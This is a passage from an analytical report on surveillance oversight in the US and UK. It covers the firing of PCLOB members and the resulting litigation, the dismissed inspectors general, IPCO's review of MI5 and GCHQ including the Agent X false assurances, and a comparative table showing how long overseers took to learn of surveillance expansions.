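The staff's April 2026 report on Section 702 came out under this policy. *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, called the report comprehensive and said it made a strong case for renewing the law. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, dismissed it as "a solo publication by Williams". That claim goes beyond the evidence, because the board attributes the report to its staff, and Williams's power to restrict their work does not show that she wrote the report or changed its conclusions.

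The lack of a dissenting view is better documented. In 2023, a majority of the board recommended that the FISA Court review each search of Section 702 data for information about an American. Williams and another member, Richard DiZinno, disagreed, and the board's report gave Congress both arguments. In 2026, Williams was the only member, so no one on the board could disagree with her. She had also published an op-ed urging Congress to renew the law.

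### How often the board has been unable to act

Congress created the board in 2004 as part of the president's office, and its members served at the president's pleasure. The White House made more than 200 changes to the board's first annual report, according to a 2007 *Washington Post* article that Walton cited. One change removed a passage on anti-terrorism programs that intelligence officials thought might raise civil liberties problems. Board member Lanny Davis resigned over the edits and later told Congress that independent oversight was impossible while the White House treated members as its staff.

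In August 2007, Congress made the board an independent agency within the executive branch. It gave members six-year terms and deleted the words about the president's pleasure. However, the new board has gone through long periods without a quorum:

| Period | Members in office | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| January 2008 to August 2012 | None | Unfilled seats |
| March 2017 to September 2018 | One | Unfilled seats |
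| Since January 2025 | One | Dismissals and unfilled seats |

By autumn 2026, these gaps totaled nearly eight of the almost 19 years since January 2008. The total may be higher because the table leaves out any period when the board had two members, which is also too few for a quorum.

The Intercept's *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017) described some of the reasons the board had empty seats. The limit on seats per party means that a president who wants a full board has to work with the other party, and a lack of cooperation had already delayed appointments under Bush and Obama. Trump had also said he was leaving hundreds of government posts empty because they were unnecessary. The board had about eight staff at the time. Its budget request for 2019 was $5 million, $3 million less than the year before, partly because it had money left over from its time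 without a quorum.

In the lawsuit, the government argued that this history showed the board could do its job without a quorum. Walton replied that the 2025 gap was different because the president had caused it by firing members, leaving one person from his own party. That difference matters for deciding whether Trump broke the law, but a board that lacks members because nobody appointed them is just as unable to open an investigation. A rule against firing members would not stop a president from disabling the board by leaving seats empty.

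### Whether an advisory board exercises executive power

LeBlanc and Felten sued on February 24, 2025. Walton, who heard the case, had restricted the NSA's searches of phone records in 2009 as a FISA Court judge. He had to decide whether Congress had limited the president's power to fire board members and, if so, whether the Constitution allowed that limit.

The board's statute does not expressly limit the president's power to remove members. Walton accepted that a six-year term does not by itself protect a member from dismissal, since the Supreme Court had treated such terms as a maximum. But he found that the board's design implied a limit. Congress had created a politically balanced group of experts to examine the executive branch and report to lawmakers as well as the president. Their job sometimes requires them to criticize the president's programs, which Walton considered incompatible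 with letting the president fire them at will.

The constitutional dispute was about whether the board exercises executive power. The government said it does, because it advises the president on national security, has access to agency information and coordinates the work of privacy officers across the government. The government also claimed the board could enforce subpoenas it obtained through the Attorney General. After the ruling, the White House said the Constitution lets the president remove people who exercise his executive authority, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025).

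Walton concluded that the board has little or no executive power. It cannot make rules, decide cases, punish anyone, order an agency to do anything or issue its own subpoenas. He saw its investigations mainly as a service to Congress. He therefore applied *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 Supreme Court decision that let Congress protect members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from dismissal without cause.

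Walton's description of the board's powers is convincing, because the NSA was free to continue the phone records program even after the board concluded in 2014 that it was illegal. The government had a stronger argument about the statute, because Congress could easily have written a limit on removal in 2007 and did not.

### The stay and the Supreme Court's decision

Walton ruled for LeBlanc and Felten on May 21, 2025, and ordered the board to treat them as members, which restored its quorum. On July 1, three D.C. Circuit judges suspended his order while the government appealed. They wrote in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025) that Congress must use very clear language to restrict the president's power to fire officials. Courts had occasionally inferred a restriction, but only for bodies that decide cases, such as a commission that ruled on war claims,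 whereas the privacy board just analyzes and advises.

The board's lack of power therefore helped LeBlanc and Felten on whether Congress could protect the members, because Walton reasoned that doing so would not take executive power from the president. But it hurt them on whether a court could infer that protection, since the appeals judges found that the board had no judicial role to infer it from. The loss of the quorum did not change the judges' minds. They pointed out that the Supreme Court had heard a similar argument about two other agencies and still kept the fired officials out of office during their lawsuits.

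The full appeals court declined to rehear the case on July 18, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal* (2025) reported that in August the Justice Department argued Congress was unlikely to have created a removal limit when it rewrote the statute in 2007. Members of Congress who supported LeBlanc and Felten argued the opposite in a brief published by the Brennan Center. They said that at-will removal would defeat Congress's decision to insulate the board from presidential control, and that lawmakers could not properly oversee surveillance without an independent board.

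On October 1, the appeals court put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, which concerned the firing of an FTC commissioner, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025). The Supreme Court ruled for Trump by 6 to 3 on June 29, 2026. It held that Congress could not protect FTC commissioners from dismissal without cause, and it overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains.

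The decision removed the precedent behind Walton's constitutional ruling, but it does not directly settle the privacy board's case. The court ruled against the FTC commissioner because the FTC performs executive functions, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts acknowledged that some offices created by Congress may have no executive power. But Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reported that his examples were the federal courts and the Federal Reserve. The appeals court had also focused on executive power in December 2025, when it upheld Trump's firing of officials from two employment boards, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Wins Independent Agency Firing Fight at DC Circuit* (2025).

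The FTC commissioners lost even though their statute explicitly limited removal. LeBlanc and Felten can still argue that a purely advisory board is different, but they would also have to persuade the appeals court that the board's statute limits removal at all.

With *Slaughter* decided, the appeals court no longer has that reason to keep the case on hold. But a victory for LeBlanc and Felten would no longer restore the quorum by itself. Felten could not have stayed past January 29, 2026, even if Trump had never fired him, so the board would have only two members, LeBlanc and Williams.

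### What the board has published since the dismissals

When Trump fired them, LeBlanc and Felten were working on the twice-yearly report to Congress, a report on facial recognition in aviation security and a new report on Section 702. They told Walton that the Section 702 report was very unlikely to be ready before Congress had to vote on renewing the law. The government called that speculative. The staff did publish a report before the April 2026 deadline, but Congress had no report from the board itself, as LeBlanc and Felten had predicted.

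The staff have finished other projects too, including a mostly favorable review, published in November 2025, of how the FBI uses publicly available information. The review found that the FBI had built in privacy protections but would need to keep reassessing new tools that combine such data. In 2026, the staff published a more critical report on how the FBI ranks domestic terrorism threats. According to PCLOB's *Events and Press*, the report concluded that the process lacked rigor and clarity and did little to determine where the FBI put its resources.

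The board has also remained active in public. In December 2025, it held a forum on "debanking", the loss of access to bank accounts, and on how the government's financial tools against terrorism affect privacy. In July 2026, Williams met the European Union's justice commissioner to discuss the board's role in protecting data that companies transfer from Europe to the United States.

The dismissals have therefore not stopped the board's work, though it is unclear whether the staff dropped any projects because of them. The greater harm is probably in investigations that never began, which would not appear in a list of publications. If an agency starts a new counterterrorism program while the board lacks a quorum, the board cannot open a project to examine it. The staff's output will also depend increasingly on how many projects remain from those approved before the dismissals.

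LeBlanc and Felten alleged in their complaint that the only purpose of the firings was to deny the board a quorum and keep information from Congress and the public. The record shows that Trump fired all three Democrats without giving a reason, kept the only Republican and left the board without a quorum, but it does not establish his motive.

Critics' doubts about the staff's independence also rest partly on inference. The report on terrorism threats shows that the staff can still publish criticism of the FBI. But that report mainly criticized the FBI's process for working poorly, not for intruding on people's privacy, so it is little evidence of whether Williams would let the staff publish a report against a surveillance program that the president wanted to keep.

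### The fired inspectors general

Trump gave "changing priorities" as his reason for firing the inspectors general in January 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Federal judge declines to reinstate eight inspectors general fired by Trump*. He did not give Congress the notice and explanation the law required. The reporter Spector wrote that eight of them sued in February for their jobs back and lost pay. Their agencies included the Defense, State and Education departments, according to the news site PYMNTS. Of these, the Defense Department matters most for surveillance, although the NSA, which is part of it, has its own inspector general.

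Justice Department lawyers argued that the president could remove an inspector general "at any time and with no preconditions". They said the notice rule did not limit that power because it was in a separate sentence of the law, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*. Under that reading, the rule would have little purpose, because a dismissal would be valid even if the president ignored it.

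On September 24, 2025, Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had obviously violated the law, but she refused to reinstate the eight inspectors general. If she had, Trump could have notified Congress, waited 30 days and fired them again. According to Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025), she concluded that losing 30 days in office was not irreparable harm that would justify a court order. She did not settle whether the notice rule was constitutional.

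The notice rule gives Congress time to question a dismissal before it takes effect. Reyes's ruling does little to protect that time, because a president who skips the notice can still remove an inspector general immediately and may owe at most some back pay.

The effect of the inspector general firings on surveillance oversight is harder to judge than that of the dismissals at the privacy board. An inspector general's office doesn't need a quorum, so its auditors can keep working after its head leaves. The Justice Department's inspector general published the findings on FBI searches in October 2025, nine months after the firings. Homeland Security's inspector general, Cuffari, was still in office in March 2026, when members of Congress asked him to investigate ICE's new purchases of location data.

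The firings let Trump nominate new inspectors general at the affected agencies, subject to Senate approval. Lawyers for the eight inspectors general who sued warned that the firings had greatly weakened their former offices and would probably lead to wrongdoing. The lawsuit did not test that prediction. But any new inspector general will know that a president fired at least 17 predecessors without the required notice and that a court did not give the eight who sued their jobs back.

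## MI5, GCHQ and the UK Investigatory Powers Commissioner

The UK Investigatory Powers Commissioner is harder to remove from office than members of the American privacy board or US inspectors general, and his office, IPCO, can refuse to approve the use of covert powers. But IPCO has approved warrants based on false information, and has inspected a police force without learning of operations it had specifically asked about.

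### Secret collection under a 1984 law

Parliament created the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's office after the public learned that British agencies had been collecting data in bulk for more than a decade. Section 94 of the Telecommunications Act 1984 let a minister secretly give phone companies almost any direction that seemed necessary for national security. In 2001, GCHQ, the agency that intercepts communications, began using these directions to obtain records of who contacted whom, when and from where. MI5, the domestic security service, followed in 2005. The 1984 act did not mention bulk data, so the collection expanded through interpretation of the law, as the American phone records program did.

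The judges who then served as oversight commissioners knew about some of the collection. Officials consulted one of them, Sir Swinton Thomas, about MI5's plans in 2004, and later commissioners informally checked parts of the work. But no statute required them to review the section 94 directions, and they did not tell the public. The government first acknowledged the collection in November 2015, when it published a draft of the law that would replace section 94.

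The campaign group Privacy International challenged the practice before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance. In October 2016, the tribunal ruled that the collection had violated the right to privacy until the government acknowledged that it was taking place. It reached the same conclusion about the agencies' use of bulk personal datasets before March 2015. These are large sets of records, such as passport data, mostly about people of no interest to the agencies.

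The tribunal accepted that the 1984 act allowed the bulk collection of communications data. It objected that the public could not have known about the practice and that supervision had been inadequate, but it considered both problems solved by November 2015. In 2018, it ruled that many of GCHQ's directions from 2001 to 2012 had been unlawful because the Foreign Secretary had left GCHQ to choose which data to demand. The earlier commissioners had known about the collection, but this had done little to limit it, since the people who might have challenged it in court did not know it existed.

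### The double lock in practice

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 gave bulk collection a clear legal basis and made it subject to the double lock, under which a judicial commissioner reviews the minister's decision that a warrant is necessary and proportionate. The commissioner applies the same principles that courts use to review other government decisions, and does not decide afresh whether the surveillance is a good idea.

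Judicial commissioners rarely refuse applications. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) lists 13 refusals among about 7,200 applications, fewer than one in 500, in the categories for which it counts refusals. Eight were for warrants to hack phones or computers, three for keeping legally privileged material, one for interception and one for a bulk personal dataset. The commissioners approved all 80 warrants for bulk interception, bulk hacking and bulk communications data.

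The low number of refusals does not prove that the judges are lenient. They asked for more information in another 93 cases, and most of those applications succeeded only after the agency supplied it or revised the application. Agencies also know what the judges expect and may drop weak applications early. But even if every request for information had led to a real change, the judges would have altered or refused fewer than 2% of applications.

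In urgent cases, an agency can begin before a judge has approved the warrant, and the judge then has three working days to decide. Nearly a fifth of the 3,028 targeted hacking warrants in 2024 were urgent. IPCO's own staff decide most requests for communications data without a judge, and the total rose by 37% between 2020 and 2024, to 345,567.

Bulk warrants raise a different problem. Each warrant lists the "operational purposes" for which analysts may examine the data, and these purposes are very broad. IPCO found that the intelligence agencies rely on the full list in the vast majority of their bulk warrants, and that nobody has ever applied to modify a purpose. It thought some descriptions might be too general, though the agencies may need broad wording to respond quickly to a crisis. Because the purposes cover nearly everything an agency does, new uses of bulk data will rarely fall outside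 them, so the double lock is a weak safeguard against such uses.

IPCO has had more success with a new method of collection. Under a data-access agreement with the United States, British agencies can obtain messages directly from American companies. An ordinary interception warrant covers up to six months of future messages, but a request to an American company can also bring back several years of stored ones. IPCO told MI5 that it was giving this difference too little thought. MI5 replied that a judicial commissioner had to consider only whether targeting the person was justified, not whether targeting each account was.

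The Commissioner disagreed and used his power to demand information to make every agency tell the judges what period its requests for stored data would cover. MI5 began making the change in late 2024. The office had noticed that the same kind of approval could now produce far more data, and it corrected the problem without a lawsuit or new statute. It could do so because it both inspects the agencies and decides what its judges need to see.

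### Wider rules for bulk personal datasets

Parliament loosened the rules on bulk personal datasets in the Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024, most of which took effect that October. Under the 2016 act, an agency needed a double-locked warrant to keep one. The new Part 7A created a lighter process for data in which people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy. The agency authorizes itself to keep the data, and a judicial commissioner must approve either the individual dataset or a whole category.

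The category option matters most for expansion. Suppose a judge approves a category for published business directories. The agency can then add another directory that fits the description without returning to the judge. This saves time on harmless material, but the protection depends on how narrowly the agency defines the category. Shortly before the new rules began, the agencies showed IPCO some draft categories, and IPCO raised concerns about how they had defined them.

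The government's draft guidance also suggested that an agency's plans for a dataset, such as building and testing machine learning models, could help show that people had little expectation of privacy in it. IPCO agreed that the planned use was relevant, but said it could also count against the agency, depending on what the model was for. A list of names that seems harmless on its own may become much more sensitive when an agency uses it to train a tool for identifying people.

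Part 7B of the act covers datasets that an agency searches but another organization holds. These warrants do require the double lock, but the judge may have to approve access without knowing exactly what the dataset contains, because the agency often does not know either. The searches are also hard to inspect afterward. A log on the other organization's computers could reveal whom MI5 is investigating, so the agencies have a good reason not to leave one. Without logs, an inspector would have little to check, as with the FBI's filter tool. IPCO warned that auditing access might in many cases be technically impossible or too risky for operations.

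### A rule that disappeared after MI5 and GCHQ broke it

Inspectors found another expansion when they examined MI5's use of communications data in 2023. MI5 had arranged for companies to give it information voluntarily, and some of them counted as telecommunications operators. Under the official code of practice, agencies should not invite such operators to disclose communications data by relying on exemptions in data protection law. GCHQ interpreted the code the same way MI5 did.

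The two agencies argued that the companies did not need an exemption. Data protection law requires companies to be open about how they use personal data, and the agencies said the statutes allowing companies to share information with them gave customers enough notice. The Commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, called it "wholly unrealistic" to expect customers to know this complex legislation. He also did not accept that people would expect a company to hand over their confidential data when no law required it to. He concluded that both agencies had breached the code.

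But Leveson also saw merit in the agencies' practical objection. The legal definition of a telecommunications operator is so broad that an agency often cannot tell in advance whether a company's data falls under the rule. The government proposed deleting the rule, and the new code that took effect on June 6, 2025 omits it. The 2024 act had made explicit that an operator's voluntary disclosure is lawful.

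The inspection worked, since it uncovered a practice that neither agency considered a breach. The government then removed the limit by rewriting the code. The limit may well have been unworkable as drafted, but removing it left the agencies freer to obtain data outside the approval system. The effect is similar to that of American agencies' purchases of location data.

### MI5's unlawful data storage

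A judicial commissioner who approves a warrant relies on the agency's account of how it will handle the data, and for years MI5's account was wrong. The law required MI5 to limit copying of intercepted and hacked material and to delete it once it had no lawful reason to keep it. MI5 could not reliably do either in one of its main computer systems. Staff had copied material, including legally privileged material, into areas where nobody reviewed it properly or deleted it on time.

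The Investigatory Powers Tribunal later found serious failings from late 2014, which MI5's senior managers should have dealt with urgently. MI5 told the Commissioner, then Sir Adrian Fulford, about them in February 2019. Home Secretary Sajid Javid informed Parliament in May, and documents from a lawsuit by the campaign group Liberty made the details public the next month.

Fulford described MI5's handling of the data as "undoubtedly unlawful". In an April 2019 decision, he concluded that judicial commissioners had approved warrants after receiving wrong assurances about storage. He could not reconcile those assurances with what MI5 had long known. He said the service was in effect in "special measures", a British term for close supervision of a failing school or hospital. He let MI5's surveillance continue, allowing further warrants on the basis of the changes it was making, and his inspectors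 returned to check those changes.

Liberty and Privacy International took the matter to the tribunal, which ruled in January 2023 that MI5 had acted unlawfully. The tribunal also criticized the Home Office, which had enough warning signs from December 2016 to ask questions. Home secretaries still kept issuing warrants without adequate inquiries until April 2019, which the tribunal declared unlawful. It did not quash the warrants, because doing so would harm national security, and it awarded no compensation.

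The storage problem was mainly a compliance failure, although it also left MI5 holding more data than the law allowed. The double lock did not catch it because the minister accepted MI5's assurances, and the judge relied on the same assurances when reviewing the minister's decision. Inspectors could have tested those assurances by examining the computer system, but they had not found the problem before MI5 reported it. Once Fulford knew, he had leverage because MI5 needed his office's approval for its next warrants.

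### Agent X and the false assurances

The best evidence of how candid MI5 has been with the Commissioner is the case of Agent X, although it did not involve an expansion of surveillance. Agent X was a right-wing extremist who worked as an MI5 informant. The BBC found that he had abused two former partners and had used his MI5 role to terrorize one of them, known in court as Beth. When the government sought an injunction to stop the BBC from identifying him, an MI5 witness testified that the service had kept to its policy of neither confirming nor denying who its informants are. But an MI5 officer had told a BBC journalist that Agent X was an informant.

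IPCO had already examined how MI5 handled Agent X, an informant. Its 2022 inspection found significant failings and required immediate action, according to *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026). In response, MI5 changed its policies and procedures, and later inspections tested the changes.

IPCO did not discover the false testimony. MI5 wrongly assured IPCO that it had followed its policy, relying on incorrect answers it had already given in court, and later repeated the assurance. The truth came out because the BBC journalist had been part of the conversation and could contradict MI5's account. Starmer (2025) told Parliament in *Provision of False Evidence by MI5* that the High Court had concluded in July 2025 that MI5 misled the court, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the Commissioner and the special advocates, who are security-cleared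 lawyers in closed hearings.

The government asked the Commissioner for a new investigation, which his deputy, Sir John Goldring, led. The office was now, awkwardly, investigating false statements made to itself, but it had good access to MI5's records. By December 2025, Goldring had obtained and reviewed a great many documents that the courts had not received, according to IPCO's *Agent X Progress update* (2025).

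His report, published on July 16, 2026, found serious and systemic failures. The officer who spoke to the journalist knew throughout what he had done and did not report it. Others in MI5 also knew, and Agent X's file contained evidence that should have prompted questions. MI5's lawyers did not explain the duty of candor to the people who supplied information for its witness statements, because they assumed everyone understood it. According to the report, MI5 should certainly have checked further before giving IPCO the second false assurance.

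Leveson said such failures "undermine the entire basis of oversight and accountability". In 2017, the FISA Court made a similar complaint about the NSA's candor. MI5's repeated assurance in the Agent X case is especially worrying because nobody needed to understand a complicated computer system to know whether an officer had confirmed an informant's identity to a reporter.

Home Secretary Shabana Mahmood promised "urgent action" to strengthen oversight of MI5 (Lawless, 2026, *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts*). MI5 had already apologized to Beth and paid her compensation. Its director general, Ken McCallum, set up a program of reforms that IPCO will monitor. On November 3, the High Court decided that contempt proceedings against MI5, McCallum or any individual officer would not be in the public interest. It left open a criminal case if the police found enough evidence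 (The Straits Times, 2026, *UK spy agency MI5 will not face contempt case for misleading evidence*).

### Police surveillance of journalists in Northern Ireland

In August 2018, the Police Service of Northern Ireland authorized covert surveillance to identify the sources of two journalists, Trevor Birney and Barry McCaffrey. IPCO's inspectors visited the force in 2019 and asked about any activity involving journalists, but the police did not mention the operation. The inspection report recorded the force's claim that it had collected no confidential material during the period. In 2024, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled that the operation was unlawful.

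*Watchdog kept in dark as PSNI spied on journalists*, from the Belfast news site The Detail, describes a second operation, from 2023, that the police did not bring to inspectors' attention. The chief constable, Jon Boutcher, said it involved only a journalist's public tweets. The police told IPCO about both operations in 2025, after they had become public. Boutcher wrote that he could find no reason or record to explain why the force had not disclosed the 2018 operation. He said the force had improved its central register of authorizations.

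Inspection was especially important here because police do not need a judge's approval for this kind of surveillance. A more senior officer must approve an operation that might obtain journalistic material, but that officer works for the same force. If the inspectors miss the operation, no other independent official is likely to see it.

McCaffrey believes that the police deliberately withheld evidence. The record does not establish that, but it does show that the omission caused harm, because the police used an incomplete inspection as evidence that they were obeying the law. According to McCaffrey, they repeatedly claimed during the tribunal case that IPCO had given them a clean bill of health. A 2024 police report also cited the office's "robust, regular and probing" inspections as a safeguard.

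A spokesman for IPCO told The Detail that its oversight does not depend on voluntary disclosure, because inspectors also read a sample of authorizations. Sampling is useful for finding common mistakes but can easily miss a rare one. If a force has 200 authorizations and inspectors read 20 at random, they have a one in ten chance of seeing any particular file. They could improve their chance of finding relevant files by searching the full register for words such as "journalist", provided the force has recorded the operation accurately.

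Inspectors are better able to obtain a document when they know it exists. In November 2023, the Commissioner's inspectors noticed that applications to authorize certain intelligence operations overseas referred to Foreign Office assessments they had not seen. In July 2024, the Foreign Secretary refused to release them, the first time any public authority had denied the Commissioner a document. Leveson made a formal demand to the next Foreign Secretary and received the assessments that September. In the Northern Ireland case, he had the same legal right to see the relevant files but did not know to ask for them.

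### Reported errors in 2024 and 2025

Public authorities must tell IPCO when they break the rules on covert powers. The three intelligence agencies reported half as many errors again in 2024 as in 2023:

| Agency | Errors in 2023 | Errors in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| MI5 | 143 | 203 |
| Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) | 20 | 14 |
| GCHQ | 59 | 116 |
| Total | 222 | 333 |

The increase may reflect closer checking and better reporting rather than worse behaviour by the agencies. MI5's errors involving bulk personal datasets rose from 43 to 113 after it began checking more carefully the reasons staff gave for examining the data. Most of these errors were typing mistakes. GCHQ's errors in bulk interception and hacking rose from 38 to 75, which IPCO attributed to better reporting and internal reviews. IPCO found no systemic failure of safeguards and no attempt to evade the law among the agencies'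 errors that year.

Police forces, other public bodies and the companies that answer their requests made another 1,730 errors involving communications data, equal to 0.5% of all authorizations. The Commissioner was more concerned about the National Crime Agency, whose errors in handling intercepted material rose from 18 to 47 and were still not falling at the end of 2024.

IPCO found no serious errors in 2024, but the legal definition is narrow. An error is serious only if it caused someone significant prejudice or harm and it is in the public interest to tell that person. In several cases, police trying to help someone in danger went to the wrong address because of an administrative mistake, but the Commissioner decided that the people there had not suffered significant harm. The number of serious errors rose to four in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *UK Minister Defends Investigatory Powers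 as Act's 10th Anniversary Nears* (2026).

### GCHQ's missing devices and mistaken suspects

In 2023, IPCO asked MI5 and GCHQ to account for their USB sticks, laptops and other portable devices. Both found that a considerable number were missing. Some of the missing devices might have held top secret material, although most were encrypted or needed a PIN. IPCO blamed a lack of proper systems for tracking the devices, and both agencies introduced new procedures.

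By the next annual report, published in October 2026, GCHQ had estimated that the number of missing devices was "in the thousands". Martin (2026) reported in *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices* that Leveson was very concerned that the agency still did not clearly know how many were missing, where they were or whether it could recover them. Some may contain data from interception or hacking. GCHQ described this as a problem of poor records rather than lost devices and said it had acted on all of IPCO's recommendations. That may be true of many devices, but without reliable records neither GCHQ nor an inspector can show that a particular device is safe.

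The same annual report disclosed that GCHQ had wrongly linked a small number of innocent people to terrorism. GCHQ had been using communications data to look for unknown suspects, but one unusual internet application made its method unreliable. On five occasions, officers stopped and detained people at ports or airports, copied the data on their devices and took their biometrics.

IPCO concluded that GCHQ could not have foreseen the problem and had acted quickly to limit the effects once it knew. That is a fair judgement about blame. But the method harmed people, and checking whether staff had followed the rules would not have been enough to prevent it. Someone also needed to test whether the method still worked as people's use of the internet changed.

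### What self-reported errors can reveal

Self-reporting works best when staff can recognize a mistake and have little to lose by admitting it. MI5 found a covert camera still taking pictures after its authorization had ended. It then reviewed its procedures, found ten similar cases and reported those too. An outside inspector might have needed years to find them all.

Self-reporting can also reveal activity inspectors would not think to look for. In 2023, the UK's housing ministry reported that a team investigating unsafe cladding on buildings had paid contractors to gather information through covert sources. The contractors' intermediaries used a cover story and spoke to 17 people, who did not know the government was behind the questions. The ministry had no official empowered to authorize this and no procedures for it. IPCO investigated, and the ministry stopped collecting intelligence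 except from open sources.

The system is much weaker when an agency does not believe it has broken a rule. MI5 and GCHQ would not have reported their voluntary data arrangements as errors, because they read the code differently from the Commissioner. The disagreement came to light only through an inspection. Now that the government has deleted the rule, the same arrangements need not appear in future error totals.

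Self-reporting also doesn't help if people who know about a serious problem keep quiet. MI5 disclosed its unlawful storage more than four years after the failings began. Its published total for 2019 was 130 errors, including 13 under "systems". A reader could not have learned from those figures that MI5 had mishandled data for years or that judges had approved warrants based on wrong assurances.

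Employees can take concerns to IPCO without going through their managers, but it received only three disclosures in 2024. It found one unsubstantiated, closed another for lack of information and was still investigating the third when it reported.

Inspections are therefore the main way to test the agencies' own reports. IPCO carried out 393 in 2024, including 36 at the intelligence agencies and the Ministry of Defence. Its budget for 2025–26 fell by about 4%, to £15.31 million. IPCO warned that further cuts could force it to inspect less often or less thoroughly, which would make it more dependent on what agencies choose to report.

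## What the cases share and where they differ

The American and British overseers have different powers, but most learned of expansions late, usually from the government. The table compares 14 episodes using the same five questions. The phone records program appears twice because the FISA Court and the privacy board learned of it seven years apart. Some episodes, such as the NSA's alert list and MI5's data storage, were mainly compliance failures, but they also show how long an agency can break its rules before an overseer finds out.

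| Episode and overseer | Start | Overseer learned (delay) | Source | Order or advice | Did the limit last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US phone records, FISA Court | October 2001 | May 2006 (4.6 years) | Government application | Approved, with rules on use | No limit on scale |
| US phone records, privacy board | October 2001 | June 2013 (11.7 years) | Leak | Advised ending the program | Yes, after Congress banned bulk collection in 2015 |
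| NSA alert list, FISA Court | May 2006 | January 2009 (2.6 years) | Government report | Court approval for each search | Lifted after six months |
| NSA bundles of messages, FISA Court | 2006 to 2008 | May 2011 (about 3 to 5 years) | Government letter | Fix the handling or stop | Partly; the NSA broke some of the new rules |
| NSA's forbidden upstream searches, FISA Court | By March 2015 | October 2016 (at least 1.6 years) | Inspector general, through the government | Withheld renewal; the NSA dropped "abouts" collection | Yes, as far as is known |
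| Drug trafficking under Section 702, FISA Court | April 2024 | 2024 (under 1 year) | Statute and application | Refused the first rules, approved revised ones | Yes, so far |
| FBI filter tool, FISA Court | Unknown | By September 2024 (unknown) | Justice Department review | Accepted the FBI's promise to report before reusing it | Doubtful; similar filters in 2026 |
| FBI exigent letters, inspector general | 2003 | 2006 or 2007 (about 3 to 4 years) | File review | Recommended tighter controls | Yes; the FBI banned the letters in 2007 |
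| Homeland Security location data, inspector general | December 2018 | October 2020 (1.8 years) | Senators' letter | Recommended that ICE stop | No; ICE bought again in 2025 |
| UK bulk communications data, earlier commissioners | 2001 (GCHQ), 2005 (MI5) | 2004 for MI5 (none); unknown for GCHQ | Consultation by officials | None | No limit; Parliament authorized it in 2016 |
| MI5 data storage, the Commissioner | Late 2014 | February 2019 (about 4 years) | MI5's report | Close supervision | Inspectors checked MI5's changes |
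| Voluntary data for MI5 and GCHQ, the Commissioner | Unknown | 2023 (unknown) | Inspection | Found a breach of the code | No; the government deleted the rule in 2025 |
| UK requests for stored messages, the Commissioner | Unknown | By 2024 (unknown) | The Commissioner's own checks | Tell judges what period each request covers | Too early to tell |
| Northern Ireland police and journalists, the Commissioner | August 2018 | 2024 or 2025 (about 5 to 7 years) | Tribunal case | None before the tribunal's ruling | Unclear |

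Several dates are uncertain. The 4.6 years for the phone program run to the government's first request for approval, but officials had told the FISA Court's presiding judge about the program before 2006. The NSA may have been collecting bundles since 2006 or only since Section 702 began in 2008. The earliest forbidden searches on record are from the first three months of 2015, but analysts could have started as soon as the court banned them in November 2011, which would make the delay nearly five years. The FBI filter has no public start date, although the Brennan Center reports that Justice Department overseers learned of it in August 2024. The inspector general found the exigent letters at an unspecified point in a year-long review. The Commissioner may have learned of the Northern Ireland operation from the tribunal case before the police reported it.

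Overseers knew about the drug-trafficking law and MI5's bulk collection more or less from the start. In the nine other episodes with usable dates, they took about 1.6 to 11.7 years to find out, with a median of roughly four. They could then take years more to act. Homeland Security's inspector general issued advice on location data 4.8 years after the purchases began.

The public record omits surveillance expansions that nobody noticed or that remain secret. It also omits most proposals that agencies dropped because they expected an overseer to object. The known cases could therefore make oversight look better or worse than it is.

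### Who found the expansions and who ended them

In eight of the 14 episodes, the overseer found out from the government, through an application, a consultation or an admission that something had gone wrong. These eight include the forbidden searches, which the NSA's inspector general uncovered. In three others, the FBI's inspector general or the UK Commissioner found the problem through their own checks. The remaining three came to light through a leak, a letter from senators and a tribunal case.

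The FISA Court discovered none of its six cases on its own. Inspections matter most when an agency thinks it is obeying the law, as MI5 and GCHQ did with their voluntary data arrangements. Leaks and lawsuits came late, but they gave the public enough information to contest the expansion itself.

Court orders mostly changed how agencies handled data. The FISA Court restricted searches of phone records for six months, made the NSA separate its riskiest bundles, and refused the drug certification for seven weeks. None of these orders permanently ended any type of collection.

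Agencies sometimes stopped a surveillance practice voluntarily, usually under pressure. The NSA gave up "abouts" collection while a judge was withholding approval, and Congress later made the ban permanent. The FBI gave up exigent letters, which had no legal basis. But ICE had no binding rule against buying location data, and it was buying the data again about two years after the inspector general's report.

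A US law ended the bulk collection of phone records, and that limit has lasted 11 years. But British lawmakers authorized bulk collection, and Congress extended Section 702 to drug trafficking, so a new law is as likely to approve an expansion of surveillance as to reverse it.

### The argument that agencies correct themselves

In 2014, Rachel Brand defended the phone program's oversight by arguing that the government had reported its own violations and the court had supervised the repairs. The wider record gives this argument some support. In five of the episodes, the government told an overseer about a serious breach that the overseer had not found and that an agency determined to deceive could have kept secret: the alert list, the bundles, the forbidden searches, the FBI filter and MI5's storage.

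The privacy scholar Peter Swire made a related argument in testimony published by the law firm Alston & Bird. He said that staff lawyers and judges at the FISA Court raise doubts over several rounds of review, and that the government may voluntarily change its application. On this view, most corrections happen before there is anything to report.

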